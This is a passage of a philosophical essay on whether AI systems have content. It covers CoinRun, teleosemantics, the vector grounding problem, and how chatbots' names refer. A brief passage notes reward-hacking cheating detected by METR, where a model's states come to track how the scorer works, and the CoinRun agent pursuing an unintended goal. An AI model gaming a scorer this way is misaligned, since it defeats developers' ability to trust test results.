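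In reinforcement learning, by contrast, an action changes the situation that the agent will face next. One common method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that will follow from taking action a in situation s. After each action, it works out how far the estimate was off:

error = R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the immediate reward, s′ is the new situation, a′ is the action there with the highest estimate, and γ is a number that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent jumps over some lava and lands next to a coin. The jump brings no immediate reward, but the estimate for the next step, onto the coin, is 10. If the estimate for the jump was 4, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 4 = 5, so the program raises the estimate for jumping because of the reward expected after it. The CoinRun agent learned by a different method that also gives actions credit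 for later rewards.

For Butlin, a system has goals when this kind of learning has shaped its behaviour. He holds that such a system remains an agent after its engineers have frozen its weights, because its outputs still come from the right kind of history. A network that learned to copy the agent's moves, the way AlexNet learned to classify images, would not be an agent even if it played identically, because its own training would not have depended on what the moves led to.

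Butlin's account seems to conflict with Langosco and colleagues' description of CoinRun because the two use "goal" differently. Butlin wants to know which standard applies to the agent's actions. By his standard, the agent's goal is more reward over the whole episode, so an agent that runs past the coin fails to achieve its own goal. He says that he is not describing what a person has in mind when acting, or what makes an animal's behaviour goal-directed instead of habitual. Langosco and colleagues want to know what the agent's behaviour is directed at, so they describe the same agent as successfully pursuing the wrong goal.

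### "But the designer chose the reward"

One objection is that any such standard comes from the designer, who decided that touching a coin would be worth 10. If the designer had made it worth −10 and rewarded the end wall, the agent would have learned to avoid coins. On this view, the agent's functions are still borrowed, like the fuel gauge's. Butlin observes that every actual form of learning comes from either natural selection or intelligent design, and so has functions of its own, which he thinks should make us more confident that learning gives rise to standards. A critic can answer that, in a machine, these functions come from the designer's mind.

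The objection looks weaker when applied to an animal. Suppose a woman trains her dog to find truffles and rewards each find with sausage. She always hides the practice truffles in plastic jars with holes in the lids, so the dog learns to dig wherever it smells plastic, and in the woods it digs up old bottles. The woman chose the task and the reward, and she wanted truffles, but her thoughts about truffles do not make the dog's state one about truffles. If the dog expects sausage when it smells plastic, it does so because sausage used to follow, and it would expect the same if a machine had dropped the sausage on the same occasions. The dog's expectation depends only on the sequence of events she arranged.

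The critic can point to a real difference here. The woman did not make sausage rewarding, because the dog's ancestors had already evolved a liking for meat, whereas the programmer decided what would count as a reward. But shepherds did something close to what the programmer did when they bred collies that herd sheep without any sausage, and so helped determine what those dogs would find rewarding. A collie that runs after a white rock, taking it for a stray sheep, has still made a mistake of its own, and we can see that without knowing what the shepherds had in mind.

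Collies descend from animals that could already see and chase things, whereas the CoinRun agent started from random weights, so the comparison with dogs can't show that the agent has content at all. It does show that choosing a reward is not enough to make the resulting content borrowed, since otherwise the collie's content would be borrowed too. The critic would need a further reason to say that the network's content is borrowed and the dog's is not. The network's lack of any earlier content is not an obvious reason, since the frog's distant ancestors had none either.

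If G means *right*, that meaning cannot be borrowed from Langosco and colleagues, who wanted the agent to go to the coin. If it means *coin*, its content matches what they wanted, but a match alone doesn't make the content borrowed. On the training-history account, G would also mean *coin* in the second team's agent, although that team only wanted something that ran to the right.

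## A language model before and after fine-tuning: what its inner states are for

The CoinRun agent learned from a single reward rule throughout its training. A chatbot is trained in several stages, each with its own test of success. An inner state from one stage may therefore acquire a new function in the next, much as the vending machine's state did when a new owner used the machine in Panama.

Reno, Nevada, is further west than Los Angeles because the Californian coast slants so far to the southeast. Many people assume the opposite, since Nevada lies east of California. Suppose that a model has an inner state, W, that occurs when a text is about where Reno is and makes the word "west" more likely than "east" in a comparison with Los Angeles. W's function depends on why training kept it.

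### Five possible sources of function

In pretraining, the error is −ln p, as it was for Othello-GPT, but p is now the probability that the model gave to the next token (a word or part of a word) in a real document. Suppose that 70% of the documents that compare the two cities wrongly place Reno to the east. A model that gives "east" a probability of 0.7 and "west" 0.3 has an average error of

−0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3 = 0.61

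The model succeeds here by predicting what people wrote. If it gives the true word a probability of 0.99, its average error is about 3.2, so training would push it towards the popular mistake.

Engineers then train the model on instructions paired with suitable answers. It is still predicting text, but success now means matching a chosen set of answers. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) describes all fine-tuning as the same procedure on more specialised data, even when human feedback determines which completion counts as correct. That is a fair description of this stage, but it fits less well when the model writes several answers itself and people choose between them.

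In reinforcement learning from human feedback, engineers use such choices to train a second program that predicts how people would rate an answer. They then adjust the model to score well with that program without straying too far from its earlier behaviour. A newer method, direct preference optimisation, leaves out the second program and lowers this error:

error = ln(1 + e^(−βd))

Here d is how much more the adjustment has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer than of the rejected one, and β sets how strongly the preference counts. If β is 1, the error falls from 0.69 when d is 0 to 0.13 when d is 2. The formula uses which answer people preferred, but not why.

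Some rewards come from a program that checks the output, for example by running the model's code against a set of tests. Developers also have purposes for the whole model, such as giving honest and helpful answers. These purposes affect the weights only through the examples, raters and checks that the developers choose.

| Source of function | Success | Failure | What happens to W if the people involved place Reno to the east |
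|---|---|---|---|
| Next-word prediction | A high probability for the word that came next | A low probability for it | Training weakens W |
| Example answers | Matching the chosen answer | Departing from it | Training weakens W |
| Human ratings | An answer that raters prefer | An answer that they reject | Training weakens W |
| Automatic checks | Output that passes | Output that does not | It depends on whether the check relies on their belief |
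| The developers' purpose | A true and useful answer | A false or useless one | W still does what the developers want |

As with the CoinRun agent, the developers' purpose gives a function to the model as a whole but not to W, so W's function has to come mainly from what training favoured. W may have more than one function, since fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights and changes them only somewhat.

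### The vector grounding problem

The philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière asked in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) whether any state of a model trained only on text could be about something outside language. They were updating a 1990 puzzle by the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who imagined someone who knows no Chinese trying to learn it from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every definition leads only to more unfamiliar characters. Harnad thought that the AI programs of the time were in the same position, because they related symbols to other symbols and only their human users connected the symbols with the world.

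Language models work with vectors, which are lists of numbers like the activations in Othello-GPT. Training gives similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts, so the vectors are less arbitrary than the symbols in older programs. Harnad's puzzle still arises, because a vector's similarity to other vectors does not explain how any of them comes to be about a city.

Researchers often say that a system needs "grounding", and Coelho Mollo and Millière separate five things that this can mean. Applied to the word "Reno", they are:

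- **Referential grounding** connects a representation of Reno with the city itself.
- **Sensorimotor grounding** connects it with sensory or motor representations in the same system, such as an image of a casino sign.
- **Relational grounding** connects it with representations of other words, such as "Nevada" and "casino".
- **Communicative grounding** happens when two speakers make sure that they both mean the American city and not the Italian river of the same name.
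- **Epistemic grounding** connects the word with stored information, such as an entry in a database of places.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding solves the problem, because the other kinds of grounding only connect representations to other representations. An image of a casino sign is about Reno only if something makes it so. They add that indefinitely many networks of representations are coherent, so something else must pick out the one that fits our world. A table of the distances between American cities fits the real country, but it fits the country's mirror image equally well, in which Reno lies east of Los Angeles instead of west. They accept that words like "and" and "or" may be exceptions, since their meanings may consist entirely of their relations to other expressions.

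They want to show that some of a language model's states have intrinsic meaning, as did the belief of the man whom a hypnotist convinced that his house was on fire. They do not claim that language models understand anything or have minds. They accept that a model's content may have come from people, and ask only whether the model now has content of its own or merely gets it from its readers.

### Two conditions for being about the world

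Teleosemantic theories suggest two conditions for a state to have content. The state must carry information about something in the world, perhaps through a long chain of causes, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information.

They think that text can satisfy the first condition. People write about Reno because they have lived there, driven through it or read what others wrote, so the city's location has influenced what the documents contain. The link is indirect, but so are many human ones. Most people have never been near enriched uranium but can think about it because they learned of it from others. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, agrees that in this respect a model's links to things are not very different from ours.

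*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) warns against treating reference as only a causal chain from a model's word back through the training data to a person and then to an object. Such chains are too common to explain content by themselves, since every copied error has one too. When Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark argued that language models represent space and time, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied in *Muddles about models* that correlation with space is not representation of it. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) similarly argues that a match in structure between a model's states and the world is not enough, but considers it a real possibility that the match plays the right role in some models.

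Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that the first condition is not enough, and rely on the second to explain how a state can be wrong. They distinguish a model's proximate function, predicting the next token, from its ultimate functions, which it achieves by predicting tokens. They mainly argue that fine-tuning can give a model an ultimate function that involves the world. Suppose judges rank a model's answers only by truthfulness, and engineers adjust the model to favour the higher-ranked ones. States that carry accurate information then persist because they help the model give true answers. On this account, W would have the function of tracking where Reno is, and a state that placed the city to the east would be false.

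They also suggest, more cautiously, that pretraining may sometimes be enough. Their best example is Othello-GPT, whose states seem to track the board because doing so helps to predict moves. Geography might work similarly. Documents contain driving distances, flight times and longitudes, and a model that kept one position for Reno could use it to predict all of these instead of learning each figure separately. It could then learn, as a separate fact about writers, when they are likely to misplace the city. The formula for the error does not settle whether any actual model works this way, which is an empirical question.

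*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* accepts, as Butlin does, that training can provide a standard of correctness. Its example is a feature in Anthropic's model Claude that corresponds to the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers strengthened this feature, Claude said its own physical form was the bridge. This shows that the feature affects what the model says. The result looks like a misapplied concept, but a feature that training had kept only because it helped predict talk about the bridge could produce the same result.

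### What changed between versions

In 2023 Coelho Mollo and Millière treated human feedback as the most convincing source of world-involving functions. They also suggested, more speculatively, that a model might acquire such a function while running, if its prompt required truthful answers, or by predicting the moves of a game. A June 2025 revision gives separate arguments for fine-tuning and pretraining, and lists only those two as possible sources of grounding. The abstract of the journal version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), states the conclusion more broadly, claiming that language models can meet both conditions without first singling out models that learned from human feedback.

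Coelho Mollo and Millière have also softened their claim about CLIP, a model that learns to match images with their captions. In the 2023 version, they said that such models fail to achieve referential grounding, because matching captions doesn't test a model against the world any more than predicting words does. In the revision, they call it doubtful that CLIP could achieve it. In a 2026 retrospective on the Brains Blog, they still held that neither images nor a body is necessary or sufficient for grounding. But they conceded that language models differ substantially from animals because they depend completely on people for their links to the world.

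In the revision, Coelho Mollo and Millière also reply to Grindrod, who found it odd that fine-tuning, a "relatively marginal procedure", should decide whether a model has content when models could already write impressive text without it. They answer that impressive output and content are separate matters, since simple animals have states with content and a complex system may have none.

This reply is right, and Dretske's example of the jay supports it, since one or two unpleasant meals were enough to give one of the bird's existing states a function. Fine-tuning may likewise connect a state produced by pretraining to the model's answers. A small change in the weights could then greatly change what the state is for. It is unclear whether the new function concerns Reno or only what people think about Reno.

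### Reno, or what people believe about it

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that current models have trouble satisfying the condition about selection. It concludes that the states of pretrained models represent co-occurrence statistics, which are facts about which words tend to appear together. Fine-tuning then redirects these states towards human beliefs, as people express them in text and in their judgements of a model's output. One can reconstruct a case for these conclusions as follows:

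1. A state represents whatever it carried information about when that information led training to keep it.
2. Training can keep a state only because of something that affects the error or the reward.
3. In pretraining, the error depends on which words follow which in the documents.
4. In fine-tuning, it depends on what people write or prefer, and when accuracy is at issue they write and prefer what they believe.
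5. So pretrained states represent patterns of words, and fine-tuned states represent human beliefs.

Suppose the judges in Coelho Mollo and Millière's example all think Reno lies east of Los Angeles. They sincerely rank answers by truthfulness, so they prefer the false answer, and training weakens W. If Reno really were east of Los Angeles, but the judges' beliefs and the documents were the same, training would produce the same model. If Reno were where it actually is and the judges knew its position, training would strengthen W. Training therefore changes the weights according to what the judges believe is true, even though their instructions mention truth.

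For most facts about cities, the two accounts agree. Judges know that Paris is in France, so a state that tracks their belief also tracks the city's location. Cases like Reno separate the accounts, as moving the coin did in CoinRun, and in those cases the reward follows the judges' belief.

Someone defending Coelho Mollo and Millière could answer that judges make different mistakes, one about Reno and another about Toronto, and that their judgements mostly agree on the actual positions of cities. A mechanism that places hundreds of cities correctly would then earn good ratings because it is correct. Its function would be to match the world, and its mistake about Reno would be like a misled bee's dance. This reply is good where errors are scattered but weaker where judges share an error, as they do about Reno. The claim that the mechanism matches what judges believe explains both its successes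 on the other cities and its reward for being wrong about Reno.

But the argument from belief may prove too much. A geography teacher marks a pupil's answers according to the teacher's own beliefs, yet the pupil comes to have beliefs about Reno, not about the teacher. The vervet monkeys suggest how the pupil might differ from the model. A monkey that looks up when it hears an alarm call relies on another monkey, but looking up helped its ancestors only when there was an eagle. Human beings presumably learn from one another for a similar reason, since what others told our ancestors was often true and acting on it often helped them. In the model's training, the judges' approval was the only benefit, whether or not they were right about where Reno was.

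Cojocariu (2026) argues in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'* that teleosemantics became credible as an account of creatures that had to feed and flee, and that it loses its force for systems selected for linguistic adequacy. In his view, such systems borrow their connection with the world from human raters. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) makes the related point that models trained only on language have access to truths about the world only through people, who can easily distort those truths. The philosopher of science Quentin Ruyant goes further in *What do Large Language Models Represent?* He thinks that models directly represent only a class of appropriate linguistic productions, which their makers construct.

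The phrase "represents human beliefs" is also ambiguous. A state that places Reno to the east could mean *the judges think Reno is to the east*, which is true, or it could have the same content as the judges' belief and mean *Reno is to the east*, which is false. Only the second reading makes it a state about Reno, with content that came from people. The case about selection supports the first reading more directly, since matching the judges earned the reward. But the judges' beliefs are themselves about Reno, and we would need a further argument to show that a state shaped to agree with them cannot inherit their subject matter.

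If it does inherit it, Coelho Mollo and Millière may be right that the state's content is intrinsic, while Cojocariu is right that it is borrowed. The same applies to the hypnotised man's belief.

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues that a system can be competent about the world, at least in the case of understanding, without having states directed at the world. It therefore does not take its conclusion to count against models' abilities. A model that represented only what people believe about American cities could still plan most trips successfully, because most of those beliefs are true.

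### Code that has to run

Wojciech Kryszak, commenting on Coelho Mollo and Millière's blog post, compared language models to simple controllers that hold a machine at a chosen setting. People tune both and judge their success, so he asked whether content needs "something other than human judgement". Automatic checks may provide it.

Suppose a model has to write a program that takes the coordinates of two cities and returns the compass direction from one to the other. From Los Angeles to Reno, the correct answer is about 348 degrees, slightly west of north. A checking program runs the code and rewards the model if the code returns the expected number.

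Code that crashes gets no reward and code that runs is not penalized, whatever the company's engineers expected. A state of the model that carries information about whether code will crash can therefore persist because of what computers do, regardless of what anyone believes. This blocks the fourth step of the argument from belief and gives a good reason to think that the state is about the program's behaviour.

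The expected number is different, because someone had to supply it. If whoever wrote the test thought that Reno lay to the east and typed 12 degrees, a correct program would fail and a program with a matching error would pass. The reward would then depend on that person's belief about Reno, just as human ratings depend on the raters' beliefs. So running the code connects the model's states with computers but not, by itself, with cities. To connect them with Reno, the check would need to depend on Reno itself, for instance by sending a car there.

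Engineers choose the check in either case, but they do not choose its result. If they are wrong about a program, their approval cannot make it run. Raters, however, choose which answer they prefer, and this difference matters to whether the content is borrowed.

Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a simpler experiment in which training also depended on results. In 2020, Hill and colleagues trained an agent in a virtual room. When it looked at an unfamiliar object, it received a sentence such as "This is a dax". The researchers then moved everything around, told it to pick up a dax, and rewarded it only if it did. Coelho Mollo and Millière have little doubt that this agent's states are about the objects in its virtual world. They contrast it with SayCan, which uses a language model to break an instruction such as "bring me an apple" into steps for a robot. The robot moves through a real room,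 but its successes and failures never changed the language model's weights, so the robot's body gives the model's states no new function.

In their 2026 post they discuss newer robot models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training combines perception, action and success. They think that some states of these models persist because the states help to choose actions that change the world in the right way. Whether this is true depends on how the robot is trained. To the extent that it learns by copying recorded movements, success means matching the person who made them, and the robot is in much the same position as a model that copies example answers.

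A check on results can also favour something other than the result its designers wanted. If training rewarded the kind of cheating that METR detected, some of a model's states could have the function of finding out how the scorer works. These states would be about something in the world, the scoring program, but not what the developers wanted them to be about.

Researchers could test the argument from belief more directly by training two copies of one model to give driving directions. The first copy would get its reward from judges who misplace Reno, and the second would get its reward whenever a simulated car following its directions arrived. If only the first copy learned to send drivers east, that would confirm that the source of the reward affects whether a model learns mistakes its judges share. The answers alone would not show what the states are for, so the researchers would also have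 to find W in both copies, edit it as others edited Othello-GPT's board state, and see which answers changed. They would still need a theory of content to interpret the result, but they would know which facts had shaped the state.

Even if the result is positive, W might not have the content people expect. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that because training is so unlike an animal's life, models' states may divide up the world in ways that match no human concept. W might track some mixture of longitude, distance from the coast and the kind of document that mentions Reno, in which case "west" would be only a rough translation.

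They also ask which part of a system has the content when a language model works with other programs. A chatbot that looks up Reno on a map before answering may place the city correctly even though W has disappeared from its weights. The model's own states would then be wrong about Reno while the combined system was right.

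## A chatbot uses a name: meaning inherited from a public language

When a chatbot writes "Reno", the word seems to name a city in Nevada, whatever the model's inner states represent. So what a chatbot's sentence means is a separate question from whether anything inside the model has content. People's names are a good test case because two people can share one. Suppose someone asks a chatbot when the author of *The Lady of the Camellias* died, and it writes "Alexandre Dumas died in 1895."

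Two French writers were named Alexandre Dumas. The father, who wrote *The Three Musketeers*, died in 1870, and the son, who wrote *The Lady of the Camellias*, died in 1895. The chatbot's sentence is true if the name refers to the son and false if it refers to the father. If the name refers to nobody, it is hard to see how the sentence could be true or false.

If a person had written the sentence, we could say she had the son in mind. But philosophers distinguish what a speaker refers to from what her words refer to, and Koch (2025), in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, asks only about the words. The two can differ when a person speaks. The philosopher Gareth Evans discussed "mouthpiece" cases, which Sainsbury (2025) describes in *"Adequate Ideas" and Proper Names*. In such a case, a bilingual friend tells you when it is appropriate to utter a certain sentence in a language you don't speak.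 When you utter it, you arguably express its meaning without knowing what it is.

However, producing the right shapes is not enough. Koch points out that a random letter generator that happened to print "Kripke was a philosopher" would not have produced an English sentence. If the chatbot has no thoughts, it understands its sentence no better than the letter generator does, so something other than understanding has to distinguish them.

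### Grindrod's argument

Grindrod, who doubted that fine-tuning could give a model's states content, is more optimistic about its words. He thinks pretraining does not give the states content either, because a model could learn to predict text in an invented language whose words stood for nothing. His argument about the words runs roughly as follows:

1. How a mental state gets its content is one question, and how a word or utterance gets its meaning is another.
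2. Someone who uses a public language relies on words that already have meanings. She has to follow its conventions, not establish them.
3. On at least two plausible theories of linguistic meaning, a speaker can do this without intending to refer to anyone.
4. Language models do what those theories require.
5. So their words can be meaningful even if the models have no thoughts behind them.

The second step answers an objection based on Grice's view that meaning depends on speakers' intentions. Grindrod borrows a point from the philosopher Emma Borg, who argued that conventions might need intentions to get started but not every time they are used later. A driverless car can follow the rule of driving on the left, although only people could have made the rule.

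The third step is harder to defend for names. On Saul Kripke's influential account, "Alexandre Dumas" refers to the son because a chain of speakers leads back to when someone gave him that name. Each new speaker joins the chain by intending to use the name for the same person as the people she learned it from. Grindrod therefore looks for theories that don't require this intention.

### Producers and consumers of a name

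Evans proposed that each name belongs to a practice in which a community uses the name for one individual and passes on information about him, some of it possibly false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that when many people share a name, one can treat each bearer as having a separate practice. There would then be one practice of using "Alexandre Dumas" for the father and another for the son.

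Evans distinguished producers from consumers of a practice. The son's friends were producers, because they could recognise him and add what they learned from meeting him. Consumers rely on information that others pass on. Everyone alive today is a consumer of his name, and we still refer to him when we use it.

Grindrod argues that a language model is a consumer too. It can answer questions about a name's bearer, then rephrase or expand its answers. Even early models that had only been through pretraining did fairly well at labelling the names in a text as those of people, places or organisations. People can be producers of some names, but Grindrod thinks a model is a consumer of every name it uses. He agrees with the sceptic that the model depends on people to keep names connected with their bearers.

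Evans required a speaker to show that she intended to take part in a particular practice of using a name, mainly because something has to settle which practice she is joining. Grindrod drops this requirement and cites a proposal by Eliot Michaelson that later conversation can settle what a word referred to. If a chatbot uses the name "Alexandre Dumas" and goes on to write "His father wrote *The Three Musketeers*", then on this proposal the name referred to the son.

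That would leave the reference unsettled if the chatbot stopped after one sentence. The user's question seems a better guide, because it was about the author of *The Lady of the Camellias* and helped to cause the answer. If the question had been about *The Three Musketeers*, the same words would have referred to the father, and the date would have been wrong.

Sainsbury objects to a different part of Evans's view, that it is easy to acquire a name but hard to think about its bearer, since that requires being able to distinguish him from everyone else. Suppose a man in a pub overhears people discussing Louis XIII and asks, "What did Louis do then?" Evans's position allows that the man might refer to the king without being able to think about him. Sainsbury replies that intending to refer to someone is already a way of thinking about him.

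Sainsbury's argument concerns speakers who have intentions, so even if he is right, it gives no reason to deny that a model's words refer when the model intends nothing. But Sainsbury also thinks that each user's intention to use the name as the others do holds a practice together. A model without intentions needs something else that plays the same part.

Koch thinks a model's design ensures that it continues the existing practice of using a name, because its makers built it to use words as its training texts use them. A woman can call her cat Alexandre Dumas, so only her intentions ensure that she continues the existing practice. Koch overstates the difference, since a chatbot will also use the name for a cat if a user asks it to. But the chatbot then follows a practice that the user started, just as the woman's friends follow hers when they ask after the cat.

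Mitchell Green considers this route needlessly controversial in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning (Reply to Koch)* (2025). He relies on J. L. Austin's notion of a phatic act, the act of uttering words in a way that is sensitive to their grammar. Green can utter a Swahili sentence about a barking dog without understanding it, and its words keep their meanings. He concludes that language models' words keep their meanings too, because the models are sensitive to grammar.

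Koch, in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, answers that a phatic act also requires an intention to produce words of a particular language. Someone whose cough sounds like "go" has not said "go". But if a model's design can replace the intention that Kripke required, it is unclear why the design could not replace this one too. The cough is not a word because English had no part in causing it, whereas English texts shaped what the chatbot writes.

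### What keeps a word in use

Millikan's theory of language leaves speakers' intentions out of the definition of meaning. In *The Language-Thought Partnership* (2014), she explains that a word or grammatical form survives because using it serves the purposes of both speakers and hearers. Its stabilizing function is whatever it does that encourages speakers to keep using it and hearers to keep responding to it in the same way. For example, people would have had little reason to shout "Fire!" if hearers had never left the building, and hearers would have stopped leaving if there had hardly ever been a fire.

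Occasional success is enough to preserve the function, as with sperm. Millikan compares this to a child who keeps pestering adults because it sometimes works. No one needs to have the function in mind, either. When a toddler says "More juice!", one function of her words may be to make someone believe that she wants juice, even if she has no concept of belief.

Some linguistic forms, such as "Hello!", have a function but no truth condition. An indicative sentence, such as the one about Dumas, has the function of producing a true belief in the hearer. It can do this only if it corresponds to the world by the rules of English, much as a bee's dance can lead other bees to nectar only if it corresponds to the nectar's location. For Millikan, the truth condition of the whole sentence comes first, and what a name refers to depends on what the name contributes to that condition. "Alexandre Dumas"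 refers to the son, in the practice that concerns him, because sentences containing the name gave hearers true beliefs when they matched the facts about him.

An utterance also has a derived function, which comes from the speaker's purpose and can conflict with the sentence's stabilizing function. A liar, for example, tries to produce a false belief with a sentence whose stabilizing function is to produce a true one. We can understand the lie only because the liar's purpose does not change what the sentence means. On this theory, a chatbot's words would likewise keep their stabilizing functions whatever its makers wanted, and whether or not it had purposes of its own.

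A chatbot's words can inherit meaning from a public language only if they belong to the same line of copies as ours. An ant that happens to trace "Nero" in the sand has not copied anything. Grindrod says a word belongs to the line only if its stabilizing function helps explain why it reappears. He thinks a language model meets this condition because, in learning to predict text, it became sensitive to the factors that led people to use each word. He excludes a bigram model, which chooses each word using only the word before it, because its analysis of those factors is too shallow.

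This condition seems too strict for single words, since Millikan requires only that a copy would have varied with its original. If the family had spelled its name "Dumat", a bigram model would have printed "Dumat" too. The bigram model instead lacks enough sensitivity to how words fit together in a sentence.

### What the makers intended

*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* gives a different explanation of why a chatbot's names refer. It imagines a father and son, both named Samuel, who share an email account and both receive automatic messages from a bank. Each message to "Samuel" refers to one of them, although nobody at the bank was thinking of either, because the general intentions of the bank's staff and programmers are enough to determine which one is meant. The essay argues that ChatGPT's names likewise refer because its makers designed it to produce true and relevant sentences, and succeeded.

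The essay rejects Koch's appeal to a chain of speakers. It argues that training treats texts only as data about which words follow which, not as sentences about anyone, much as someone could count how often "and" occurs in philosophy books without caring what the books say. But a count of "and" depends very little on what the philosophers were writing about, whereas the words that surround "Alexandre Dumas" in the training texts depend a great deal on what the two men of that name did. The essay also cites ChatGPT's own account of how it works as a reliable summary of public documents, but a description of the mechanism does not settle whether the names it produces still refer.

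The two explanations agree about some cases. The essay accepts that the model's sentences could not be true or false if people had not written its training texts, and that an accidental duplicate of the model would not state truths. The explanations differ when the makers want something other than truth.

Suppose a company builds a model to write historical novels, and it writes "Alexandre Dumas climbed down from the carriage and cursed the rain." If meaning comes from the public language, the name refers to one of the two writers of that name, as it would in a novel by a person, even if the scene never happened. If names refer because the makers wanted true sentences, it is hard to see why the name refers in this sentence. The essay could appeal to a more general intention, that the model should use English words as English speakers do. That gives the right result, but only because English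 speakers have already given the words their meanings.

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, raise a similar difficulty. One team might build a model to measure how probable sentences are, and another might build the same model as a chatbot. It would be odd if only the second team's model produced meaningful text.

Makers' intentions matter more when the makers give a word a new use. If a company names its customer-service chatbot "Dumas" and trains it to introduce itself that way, the name refers to the chatbot in "Hello, I'm Dumas." The company has started a new practice, and no earlier use of the name could explain what it refers to here.

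### Libraries and printing presses

Grindrod thinks language models use words meaningfully in much the same sense as people do. On another view, the models only transmit what people have written, as libraries and printing presses do. The psychologist Alison Gopnik and her colleagues have described them as a "cultural technology" of this kind. Lederman and Mahowald develop the idea into a position they call bibliotechnism, which also holds that the models have no beliefs, desires or intentions.

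Lederman and Mahowald distinguish basic meaning, which belongs to words that an agent directly produces, from derivative meaning, which belongs to copies. If the wind blows a page about Dumas into a faulty photocopier, the copies refer to Dumas although nobody meant to make them. They stipulate that only things with beliefs, desires and intentions can produce basic meaning. A bibliotechnist, who denies that language models have these attitudes, must therefore hold that a model's words have either derivative meaning or no meaning.

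Lederman and Mahowald argue that a model can inherit meaning from its training texts and still write meaningful sentences no one has written before. They begin with a program that picks single words at random from its training texts. Each word refers to what it referred to in the original, but if the program happened to print "Alexandre Dumas died in 1895", the words would not make up a meaningful sentence, because they came together by luck. A second program takes a sentence and replaces each name with another. Given the sentence about Dumas, it might print "Plato died in 1895". This is false but meaningful, even if nobody has written it before, because the program reliably preserves the sentence's grammatical structure.

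A grammatical sentence can still be nonsense. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that language models pass on intelligibility, where a string is intelligible if someone could understand it by the conventions of the language. A model trained on intelligible text mostly writes intelligible text, and one trained on gibberish would write gibberish. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that a new sentence can inherit both its words and what binds them together from the training texts.

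This defends the library comparison well against the objection that libraries never produce new sentences. But it does not show that a chatbot uses "Alexandre Dumas" in a lesser sense than people do. A schoolteacher's use of the name also inherits its reference from earlier speakers, and she did nothing to connect it with the man. She may differ from the chatbot in having a thought about Dumas when she uses the name, and Lederman and Mahowald's definition of basic meaning already includes that difference.

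### A name that no one has used before

Inheritance cannot so easily explain a name the model has invented. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a real historical figure, make up an unrelated name for that person and state true facts about them without ever revealing who it was. GPT-4 wrote about "Marion Starlight", who took part in the French Revolution, grew increasingly paranoid, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety, and died in the Thermidorian Reaction, the revolt against the Terror. They think the name plausibly refers to Robespierre, even though no text in the training data used that name for him.

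In a stronger example, the chatbot names something new. Suppose a user asks it to draw a house with keyboard characters, name the parts and describe them. It draws a house with a crooked chimney and writes, "Let's call the chimney Bertram. Bertram leans to the left." If the chimney does lean to the left, the second sentence seems true, so "Bertram" seems to refer to the chimney, which did not exist until the chatbot drew it.

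A bibliotechnist has to find the source of the reference in somebody's mind. Lederman and Mahowald consider four candidates besides the writers of the training texts:

| Possible source | How the new name would refer | Lederman and Mahowald's objection |
|---|---|---|
| People who gave feedback in training | Their judgements connect the model's words with the world | Models without this training also write text that seems meaningful |
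| The model's makers | They have a general intention that covers new names, as a thermometer's makers intend it to report temperatures nobody has thought of | The same model could come from makers with no such intention |
| The user | She intends the new name to refer to whatever the text describes | A random process could produce the same request by luck |
| The reader | The name refers to whatever would give readers the most knowledge | A frog whose croak sounded like "rain", and came only before rain, would be using an English word |

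They think the most promising option for bibliotechnists is the appeal to readers, which the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever have developed. For Bertram, the user seems a more natural choice, since she asked for the names. The objection about random requests is convincing only to someone who is sure that the name would still refer if nobody had asked for it.

Another answer does not depend on any of these people. English has a convention for introducing names. "Let's call the chimney Bertram" contains only one new word, and the convention determines what that word will refer to. If a model can inherit the rules for combining words into sentences, it can presumably inherit this convention too, just as a bee can perform a new dance by an old rule. Lederman and Mahowald point out that, on the standard theory, nobody can introduce a name without an intention. A parrot that squawked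 the sentence would certainly not have named a chimney. But the parrot would have done so whether or not there was a chimney, whereas the chatbot's sentence depends on what it has drawn.

Convention doesn't settle whom "Marion Starlight" refers to, because the chatbot never states whom it means. The clues don't quite settle it either, since Louis de Saint-Just also served on the Committee of Public Safety and went to the guillotine with Robespierre. The paranoia suggests Robespierre, but if a person had written the riddle, the answer would depend on whom she had chosen. So if the name definitely refers to Robespierre, something about the model must make it so.

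Lederman and Mahowald suggest that the model may have intended to refer to him. They appeal to interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. Dennett and Davidson are among its defenders. A good explanation makes accurate predictions, covers a wide range of situations and is easy to apply. If someone tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history, we can easily predict that it will describe Lu as reading French and teaching students by supposing that it believes what it was told. Predicting the same answers from the model's weights would be far harder. But supposing that an apple wants to fall doesn't help us predict anything, unless we can tell independently when the apple wants to.

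They claim only that invented names are some evidence that models have attitudes in this undemanding sense, which does not require consciousness. They also have some sympathy with a bibliotechnist who accepts that most of a model's text is meaningful but denies that its invented names refer.

One could test whether GPT-4 had chosen anyone by returning to the same point in the conversation many times and asking who Marion Starlight was. If it always answered "Robespierre", that would be some evidence that it had chosen him. If it sometimes answered "Saint-Just", the name probably referred to nobody in particular until GPT-4 had to answer. But the clues in the text could also produce consistent answers, so researchers would also need to find an inner state that stood for Robespierre and edit it, as others edited Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board.

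If they found such a state and it had content of its own, the name would get its reference from the model. A reader who told a friend that Marion Starlight had died in the Thermidorian Reaction would then be using a name that a machine had introduced.

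## A chatbot invents a court case: misrepresentation, malfunction or bullshit

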